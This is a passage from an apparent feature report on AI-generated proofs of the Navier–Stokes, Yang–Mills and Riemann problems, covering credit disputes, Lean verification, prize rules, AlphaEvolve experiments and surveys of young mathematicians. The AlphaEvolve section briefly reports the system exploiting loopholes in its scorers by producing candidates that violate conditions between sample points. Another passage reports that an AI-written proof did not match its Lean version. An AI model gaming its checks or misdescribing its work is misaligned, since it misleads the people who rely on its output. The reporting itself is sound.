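Buckmaster says that Bubeck offered him two ways to divide the credit. In one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster would write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, without Alpöge, and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem, although he had not seen the proof. Buckmaster declined both, and when he said he might go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

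Bubeck replied that he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic once he knew that the pair had used Anthropic's models. He apologized for the question about Buckmaster's career, calling it an extremely poor choice of words and the opposite of what he meant. OpenAI says it contacted the pair to offer to release the results together and recognize their priority, when it still believed that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Their claim to the result on the Euler equations with a force is secure, and OpenAI now recognizes their priority for it.

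OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that this hides where the strategy came from and what the staff and the agents each contributed. OpenAI's web page partly answers this by describing the staff's decisions, but it does not name the people who made them.

### How a solution earns the prize

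The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly. A refereed journal of international standing must first publish the solution. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians in general must have accepted the solution by the end of that time. The institute's scientific advisory board then decides whether to consider it, with help from specialists, and the institute's directors make the final decision.

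The board must also consider whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. If it does, the board may, but does not have to, recommend that the prize citation mention those people or that they share the award.

OpenAI released its proof on its own website, which does not start the two-year wait. If a journal published the proof in March 2027, the Clay Institute could not consider it before March 2029. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute could still have to decide whom to honor, since it does not rely on applications.

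Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could qualify under the clause on earlier insights. They would have a strong case if a solution used their layers. OpenAI's proof uses a different mechanism, so the board would have to decide whether opening up a route still counts as a crucial insight.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not committed to a winner or a date. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 11, 2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's procedure for judging solutions and assigning credit as deliberately unhurried. By December the institute had a second case to consider, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) acknowledges that the rules come from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but stands by their principles, which it gives as correctness and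 "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

A Lean proof satisfies the first principle. The second depends on people like Lei and Ren, who wrote in their exposition that they claimed no original contribution. In late November they went further, replacing several parts of OpenAI's argument in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). For example, they needed only a finite construction to correct the large-scale flow, where OpenAI's model had used an infinite series of adjustments. Work of this kind could help OpenAI's theorem qualify for a prize, though the people who do it would probably not receive the prize themselves.

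The institute has awarded only one Millennium prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians published the detailed accounts that convinced the field, but in 2010 the institute offered the $1 million to Perelman alone. He refused it. Daily Baltic reports that he objected to the institute's decision to leave out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

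Hamilton had introduced the Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space much as heat evens out temperature, and had proposed using it to prove the conjecture. Perelman dealt with some breakdowns in the flow that Hamilton could not. Hamilton's claim to a share was stronger than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's claim on OpenAI's proof, because Perelman used Hamilton's process throughout. Perelman also acknowledged this debt in his papers, while the first version of OpenAI's paper did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

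### The same complaint about Yang–Mills

In October OpenAI sent a committee of five outside experts a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a precise mathematical object. Proving this existence is half of another Millennium problem. The committee withheld the material while it checked whether the proof was correct and its credits were fair.

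In its November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered in Lean was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. It also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The committee does not say whose work this was, so readers cannot judge how serious the omission is.

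The missing references in the Navier–Stokes paper were not a single lapse under the pressure of a race. First Proof's reviewers had found inadequate citations in most of GPT-6 Astra's answers, and in September the mathematicians' advisory group had asked companies to search the literature before releasing a proof. Such a search would cost OpenAI far less than it spent finding the Navier–Stokes solution.

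One advantage of the committee's check was that its members were not claiming the result themselves. Buckmaster was in a weaker position when he raised the issue of credit for Navier–Stokes because he had a competing project. But other people objected that the committee kept the proof from them during the check. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it wants physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion. Until they do, it will immediately release whatever OpenAI sends it, marked as unassessed, and examine the credits afterwards.

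## Whether a proof that nobody understands helps mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis

Lei and Ren could rewrite the Navier–Stokes proof for human readers because OpenAI had published a paper along with its code. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge posted only a four-page note and an archive of 17.4 million lines of Lean on November 20, 2026. A day later, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but could not explain why.

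### What the hypothesis says about primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so about 1 in 14 numbers is prime near a million and 1 in 28 near a trillion. Adding up these chances for every number from 2 to x gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498.

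The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prediction can miss. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

```text
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...
```

This sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2.

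Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the difference between the predicted and true counts. The first is near 1/2 + 14.13i, and its wave completes a cycle each time x grows by about 56%. A zero's real part determines how fast its wave gets taller. If the real part is 1/2, the wave grows like √x, but a zero with real part 0.9 would add a wave that grows like x^0.9 and eventually becomes much larger than the others. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the size of the difference is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for all x of at least 2,657.

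| x | Primes up to x | Actual error | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 129 | 550 |
| 10¹² | about 37.6 billion | about 38,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 10²⁴ | about 1.8 × 10²² | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, calls this the best possible control over the count. The control over individual gaps between primes is much looser. In 2019 Emanuel Carneiro, Micah Milinovich and Kannan Soundararajan proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the gap after any prime p above 3 is at most 0.88 · √p · ln p. For a prime near a trillion, this bound allows a gap of 24 million, but the largest gap below a trillion is 540.

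Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that sort primes by their remainders. Mathematicians can use them to count separately the primes that end in 1, 3, 7 and 9, with a similar limit on the error.

### The outline of the argument

Mathematicians do know the general structure of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps. The estimate is that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below a limit throughout some ranges of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes. The second step rules out zeros to the right of the line, because such a zero would push the sum over the limit somewhere in those ranges. The third step rules out zeros to the left, because the mirror symmetry of the zeta function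 would give any such zero a partner on the right.

Lean also accepted the last two steps separately, with the estimate as an assumption. What mathematicians don't understand is therefore mostly the estimate.

In a note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge traces the estimate to an argument Sergei Stepanov made in the 1960s about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated root at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold root, there are at most 100 solutions.

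Derivatives make repeated roots easy to recognise, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

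He says he contributed the plan of combining two ideas from a simpler problem and found the corresponding situation for the primes, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs 41 days, from OpenAI's announcement of a result on October 6 to November 16.

### Who checked the code

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, as Torres recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

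The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on November 21. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so Alpöge had no chance to word it in his favor. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

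To answer the last question, the communities ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound. The export contained only data, so no malicious program hidden in the original files could run during these checks.

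Computers can check a formal proof quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker went through the entire export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files, run at the University of Waterloo, also found no errors.

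Many of the lines may be unnecessary. The blog Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found vacuous definitions in the code. A lemma about objects that cannot exist is trivially true. Such lemmas make the proof longer and harder to read but do not weaken it, because the kernel checks everything on which the final theorem depends.

Alpöge admitted on November 23 that the code was full of junk and apologised for a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). His note had said that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He now said that he had made the number up because he finds big numbers hilarious. Some journalists had taken it literally, and Forshaw (2026) repeated it as late as December 4 in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The joke also made it seem that nobody could write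 the proof down at a length people could read.

### What mathematicians gained at once

Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These theorems depend only on whether the hypothesis is true, not on how it was proved, so a proof of 17 million unreadable lines is as useful for them as a short, elegant one. For example, the 2019 theorem about gaps between primes now holds without any condition.

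A result about testing for primes shows what the generalized version adds. If n is prime, raising any smaller positive whole number a to the power n − 1 and dividing by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 4, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 = 15 × 1,092 + 4. The test therefore proves that 15 is not prime, without finding a factor. Some composite numbers, such as 561, pass this test for every a that shares no factor with them, so Gary Miller devised a stricter version in the 1970s.

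Miller proved that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number n fails his test for some small a. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to try values up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 values, and a number that passes for all of them is certainly prime. That hypothesis has now been proved. Mathematicians had already found another fast test in 2002 that needs no unproved hypothesis, so the proof's benefit here is the certainty that Miller's simpler method never fails.

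Some well-known theorems still depend on unproved versions of the Riemann hypothesis. One concerns the length of the repeating block in the decimal form of 1/p, where p is a prime. For 1/7 the block is 142857, which has six digits, the most possible for a division by 7. The block for 1/11 has only two. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that about 37% of primes have a block of the greatest possible length, assuming the Riemann hypothesis for a wider class of functions than the one Alpöge covered. Alpöge expects the method to reach that class with more time.

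### What they still lack

A few days after the announcement, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Knowing why would show number theorists which properties of the zeta function force its zeros onto the line, and so which other functions must behave the same way. It might also give them a technique for problems unrelated to zeros.

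The breadth of the argument makes this harder. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that well enough to tell an essential step from a detour. Alpöge thinks the difficulty shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If he is right, the main benefit to mathematics would come from definitions that make the proof short, which nobody has yet.

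There is some early evidence that others can reuse the method. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended it within ten days to whole families of number fields, which are enlargements of the ordinary fractions. The extension still assumes three published theorems that Axiom has not formalized. Extending the method this way is a good sign for it, but weaker evidence that people understand it, because an AI system may be able to adapt an argument that no person can explain.

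### A weaker theorem that experts understood in two weeks

OpenAI's October release contained a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, it shows that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. By symmetry, the strip where zeros could lie has none below 1/8 either, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude only a thin region at the edge, whose width shrinks towards zero.

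The error in counting primes up to x is then at most roughly x^(7/8). Ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 32 billion for x = 10¹², nearly as large as the number of primes (37.6 billion), so it is almost useless at that size. At x = 10²⁴ the bound is about 5% of the count, and that percentage keeps falling as x grows.

Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Miller's test is an example. By a standard argument, excluding zeros with real part above 7/8 guarantees that every composite number n has some fairly small a that exposes it, but the limit on a grows roughly like the eighth power of ln n, instead of the square under the full hypothesis. For a 100-digit number, that means around 10¹⁹ values instead of 106,000. In cases like this, mathematicians had gained the theorem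 six weeks earlier, and the full hypothesis improved a number in it.

Experts understood this proof much faster. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19, thirteen days after the release, that number theorists had worked out its argument. They had a 199-page paper as well as a Lean version. The proof also combined ideas they already knew, some of which Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered. Mathematicians had long expected such a theorem to require new concepts, but Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

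An AI proof can therefore be easy to understand when it is written as an ordinary paper and specialists in its methods are available. Proofs that depend on new ideas may be harder, since no one would already be familiar with those ideas.

### A human proof released too early

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on the problem for twelve years, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil described the work as "all human, with no AI". The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months, and the plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it.

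Masullo started from a formula by Alain Connes that relates finitely many primes to the zeros, and tried to extend it to all primes. He then argued that, under a particular way of measuring functions, only zeros in a narrow strip around the line could appear in the formula. Making the strip ever narrower was supposed to leave only the line.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad said that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10. By November 30, McBurnett reports, a public project of about ninety people and their coding agents had formalized the draft in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors can be repairable slips in so long a text. The serious finding was that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis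 itself.

The draft is therefore not currently an independent proof. Alpöge's theorem implies that the disputed step is true, but using the theorem to justify the step would make the other 940 pages unnecessary. Masullo would have to prove the step without it.

Conrad said the AI announcement had left Vakil and Masullo with two bad options, publishing an unfinished paper or watching a company take the credit first. With another year, they might have found the flaw in private. Masullo's draft was far easier to follow than Alpöge's code, and an expert who had spent months reading it still thought it looked good. The draft's failure is a reason to want a formal check even for a proof that people can read.

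### Whether AI has sped up the explaining

Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas from Alpöge's code would take years. Alpöge expected the proof to become much simpler, "likely immediately". He was right about the length, as the work of the first ten days shows:

| Date | Work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| November 21–22 | Michael Rubinstein's guide, first 164 pages and then 265 | The main estimate depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
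| November 25 | A new Lean version by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, in 300,000 lines or a compact 76,000 | Readers still have to extract the ideas from code |
| By November 30 | Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shorter proof | It is an outline |
| By November 30 | Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account | It takes some steps on trust and lists them |

AI systems did much of this work. Sernau's group used Claude, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The readable Lean version is 58 times shorter than the original. A person reading a line a second for eight hours a day could finish it in about ten days, compared with 604 for the original. All six kernels that Rubinstein's group ran accepted the compact version, which is shorter still.

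A shorter text can still be hard to understand. Rubinstein's 265 pages explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main estimate, but the difficulty lies in the estimate itself, and there the guide relies on the thirteen hypotheses. Rubinstein is open about this and calls the guide a work in progress. Buzzard's remark that he didn't know why the theorem was true dates from about when the guide appeared, before the shorter proof, so his view may have changed.

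An AI-written explanation may also describe a different argument from the one that Lean checked. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof. Mathematicians therefore have to check the new accounts of the Riemann proof as they would any other paper. Naskręcki reduces this problem by linking each part of his map to specific lines of Lean.

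So far AI has clearly shortened the proof, helped people navigate it and helped them find mistakes in Masullo's rival draft. Nobody has shown that AI helps experts understand an argument faster. Thirteen days for the quasi-Riemann result is fast, but that proof was much easier to approach, and its readers included people who had invented some of the techniques. It would be a useful sign of progress if a number theorist who had no part in the Riemann proof gave the kind of expert-level talk that Tao asks of authors, including the main estimate.

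### Who pays for it

No single institution organized the work on the Riemann proof. Members of the Lean community offered computers for the checks, Rubinstein's checks ran on the University of Waterloo's servers, and Anthropic employees wrote the shorter version. This was enough because the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and people wanted to work on it immediately. Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release will attract far fewer volunteers.

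The workshops and conferences that OpenAI promised in October would help mathematicians understand a result like the quasi-Riemann theorem, which a few specialists can teach to the others. They would help less with an obscure theorem whose proof someone must first spend months rewriting, because that person would need a salary.

Students at the California Institute of Technology arrived at another model after an argument over a "Mathathon" they had planned. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes their plan for 100 teams to use AI on open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI each offered $1 million in computing credits. Several thousand people signed a letter against the event because they feared it would produce many poor papers and that companies would take credit for students' work.

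A graduate student who had signed the letter then suggested looking for new proofs of old theorems, and the organisers and some of their critics agreed. They began collecting long and difficult proofs, including one of more than 250 pages that fills an entire 1963 journal issue. Both AI companies left the event. A nonprofit that Tao leads and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding and practical support. Under the new plan, the teams would still have 40 hours to find a proof, but some would then spend two months rewriting their work with mentors.

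## Which mathematicians can use the tools, and what for

Few mathematicians can run 10,000 agents on a Millennium problem. Mathematicians who use AI mostly give it smaller tasks within their own projects and decide for themselves which of its answers to trust.

### Everyday uses

Mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI at the July 2026 congress most often described using AI to search the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help him. Now AI directs him to the results he needs, and he studies them himself. Igor Pak of UCLA says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that ChatGPT finds connections that Google Scholar misses.

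Someone still has to check the answers. A respondent to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of graduate students and postdocs, asked a model about a small lemma. The model correctly answered that the lemma was true, but its proof was faulty. It also described the lemma as well known but couldn't produce a reference.

Another respondent uses AI to test ideas for solving a problem. The model usually produces a counterexample or a lemma that would be almost harder to prove than the original claim. The respondent then revises the idea and tries again.

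Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT in a larger research project to construct a cellular automaton with some special properties. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to one rule about their neighbors. He thinks this example would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program.

Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in October 2025 to settle a question open since 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a valley. The simplest method always steps in the steepest downhill direction. Nesterov's is faster because it adds momentum, so earlier steps carry over into later ones, as with a rolling ball. But nobody could prove that the ball always comes to rest instead of swinging back and forth across the valley. ChatGPT produced one wrong proof after another, but many contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the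 correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He had a simplified case after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He has since taken leave to work at OpenAI.

Ravi Vakil and two colleagues were studying ways of placing a sphere inside certain higher-dimensional spaces. A Google DeepMind system proved a simple case so clearly that they saw how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. Vakil believes he would have found the proof himself given enough time, but says he isn't sure.

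Formalization has also depended on human preparation. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* describes Math Inc's verification of Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs as a collaboration with mathematicians, who had started on the eight-dimensional case in 2024 by writing a detailed plan of the argument for the formal version to follow.

### AlphaEvolve and 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of mathematicians working with an AI system. For a few months in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and Terence Tao gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two. The paper describes all 67, including the failures. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched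 it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

One of the problems is like loading dice. With two ordinary dice, 7 is the most common total because six of the 36 combinations produce it. Suppose instead that each die can land on any number in an interval of length 1/2, and that someone can load both dice in the same way. The aim is to spread the totals as evenly as possible. The score is the peak height of the curve showing how likely each total is, and lower is better.

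| Way of loading the dice | Height of the peak |
|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 2 |
| A formula that was once the conjectured optimum | π/2, about 1.571 |
| Best known before the AlphaEvolve work | 1.50992 |
| Proven limit that no loading can beat | 1.28 |

AlphaEvolve does not adjust the loading directly. It keeps a collection of programs that each search for a good loading within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. It then repeats this cycle:

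```text
a language model writes variations on the best programs
      → each new program searches for a good loading
      → a scorer measures the best loading each program found
      → the best programs go back to the language model
```

Evolving programs helps because a language model is slow and expensive to run, while a program it has written can test millions of candidates cheaply. Each new program also starts from the best loading found so far. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

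This only works if a scorer can tell which of two imperfect attempts is better. A peak of 1.52 is better than one of 1.53, so the search can move toward lower peaks. Flawed proofs can't be ranked this way, because a single remaining gap could take a minute to fill or be impossible to fill. The score should also reflect small improvements. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the number of touching pairs stays the same while two cylinders move closer together, so Georgiev and colleagues did better with a score that depended on the distances between them.

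A good example also can't raise the limit of 1.28, because that requires an argument that covers every possible loading. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

The mathematicians chose the problems and usually spent up to a few hours setting each one up. They also had to close loopholes in the scorers. When a scorer checked a condition only at sample points, AlphaEvolve could find candidates that violated the condition between those points.

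The mathematicians' hints made a large difference. One problem asks for a set of points in a finite plane of q² points, such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set. At first AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For q near 10,000, that is about a million points instead of roughly 90,000, ignoring constant factors. The mathematicians could give this hint because others had already achieved the result. Nobody can give such a hint with certainty for an open problem.

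For the three-dimensional case of a related problem, AI systems handled every step from discovery to formal proof. AlphaEvolve found a construction, Google's Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### A pattern that nobody had asked for

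In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about ways of ordering a deck of cards. Mathematicians arrange these orders in a network, where each step up swaps two cards so that the higher one comes first. With three cards, this is the part of the network between 213 and 321:

```text
         321
        /   \
     231     312
        \   /
         213
```

Ellenberg and four colleagues wanted to find two orders with the most complicated part of the network between them, by a particular measure. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and wrote about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of 2, such as 16, about five lines were enough. The group studied those lines and found that they produced hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of the square above. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, said the structure had been in front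 of mathematicians for 50 years.

The system answered a different question from the one the group had asked, and people had to know the subject to notice. Williamson says he can now do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks, although most of his experiments don't work.

### How many mathematicians use AI

There is no good estimate of how many mathematicians use AI. The most useful figures come from the survey of early-career researchers that Brandenberger and two colleagues in MIT's mathematics department ran from September 17 to October 8, 2026. They received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the replies came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

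Most survey respondents use AI at least a little. A question about which tasks they use it for received 227 answers, and most of the people who skipped it use AI only minimally. But *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 55% dislike using AI for research and 31% like it. One respondent would prefer never to use it but feels pressure to keep up with people who do. Widespread use is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians welcome the tools.

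The researchers spread the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they warn that it is not rigorous. People who were upset about AI, or people who use it a lot, may have been keener to reply. The survey also leaves out professors.

Other questionnaires do not fill the gap. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol started one with public, free-form answers and wrote in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) that it would definitely not be rigorous. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared an anonymous online poll in which mathematicians rate statements about AI. It is open only to people who have published a journal article in the last five years, which excludes graduate students whose first paper is still under review. A better survey would select people at random from department lists and record what they had used AI for in the past week.

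### Who has access

Mathematicians have often needed a connection to a company to use the most powerful systems. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve, so Wagner ran it for Ellenberg's group. Vakil's team worked with two people then at Google DeepMind, one of whom had built part of the system. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with his employer's unreleased models.

Some of these methods are available to everyone through open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Such systems can be cheap to use. Georgiev and colleagues found that a small model could beat the old record on the dice problem for a few dollars in model fees, though it needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On the harder problem about points in a finite plane, the small model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

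ProofCouncil, which an academic team built on the public model GPT-6 Astra, did better in First Proof's October test than that model did alone. But its run cost $1,888, and First Proof's organisers worry that the cost of computing may become a barrier to basic research.

Students already pay for much of their own access. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they pay for a subscription, 62% use their own money, 23% have access through a department or university, and 20% through an advisor or research group (respondents could choose more than one answer). DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for ChatGPT's top subscription, though some may have had help, since the survey asked about models and payment separately. ProofCouncil's single run cost more than nine months of that subscription.

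The companies have begun to fund work to close this gap. On October 15, the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that supports mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million and will also provide models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude, so not all of the $15 million is cash. The foundation manages the grants, which meets the advisory group's request that nonprofit institutions distribute the money. It also invited applications for *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (Simons Foundation, 2026), due December 1.

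DeepTech also reports that Anthropic is giving researchers free Claude credits through bodies including the Simons Foundation and the National Science Foundation, and that OpenAI expanded free access for academics in November, aiming to reach up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. Credits make released models cheaper, but they don't let outsiders repeat results that came from internal models.

Critics think the $15 million is small and that too much of it will go to checking the companies' own output. If a postdoc costs $100,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the whole sum would pay for 75 two-year positions. Early-career mathematicians are more worried about whether they will have jobs.

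### When a thesis problem disappears

One survey respondent said their group showed a visiting graduate student from another university some unfinished work, which the group had agreed to do with little help from AI. The visitor then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof for one of the problems. Nobody was surprised that AI could solve it, but it was unnerving that the visitor had tried without telling them.

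Another respondent has seen collaborators' papers lose their purpose after AI companies announced results on the same questions. A third has given up at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a problem only for a model to solve it. Respondents also report sharing less, and one thinks it is no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in papers. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how often AI solves a student's thesis problem first. But fear alone can make people secretive, which leaves students hearing about fewer unpublished ideas and finding fewer people to work with.

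Easy problems matter most at the start of a career. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed some simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably do them now, but the respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent advises giving such problems to students anyway. Supervisors can do this as long as nobody else publishes the answer first, or hiring committees don't mind if someone does.

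Proving theorems has been the main measure of achievement in mathematics for decades, according to Harvard CMSA's report on its October research summit. One respondent pointed out that tenured professors showed their ability before AI could do the same work, and asked how a future hiring committee could judge someone whose papers a model can reproduce. Another, who avoids AI in order to learn, has fewer publications than students who use it.

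Respondents also fear there will be fewer jobs. One compared $2,000 worth of AI use with a $40,000-a-year postdoc and did not trust administrators to choose the postdoc. Romero reads the charts as showing that 76% expect AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job and 77% feel less motivated to do research. Brandenberger and colleagues were most struck that 69.9% had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics.

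That last figure measures how respondents felt about their plans, and some may stay. Almost all replied before OpenAI's October release, and all replied before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so attitudes may have changed since.

The survey also raises a problem for Tao's proposal to reward people who explain AI's proofs. DeepTech reports that more than half of respondents would no longer want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. A person can walk across and find every plank solid, but won't know why the bridge is where it is without having climbed through the valley. Another doubted that anyone would pay for explaining proofs on a large scale. Departments that give more credit for explanation may therefore need to leave students time to attempt problems themselves.

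### What departments are trying

On September 17, the day the survey opened, 24 mathematicians began a two-day meeting at Harvard to discuss doctoral programs. They also heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department. The participants came from 13 prominent North American universities, which have the resources for changes that a small department may not be able to make.

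In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT suggest judging people more by their talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring when their papers are no longer strong evidence of their ability. This would make it harder to pass off a model's work as one's own. It would also take far more of a committee's time than counting papers, and could favor confident speakers.

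A group of researchers in symplectic geometry wrote Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They say AI has affected doctoral students more than anyone else, and insist that mathematicians must keep deciding which questions are important. They accept that their advice may soon be out of date.

### What small teams can now attempt

Optimists reply that AI lets a few people take on work that used to need many. Gómez-Serrano says an expert in the right field might have matched any one of the AlphaEvolve results in a few months. His group of four got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where none of them was an expert. Tao expects mathematicians to study thousands of problems at once and look for statistical patterns among them.

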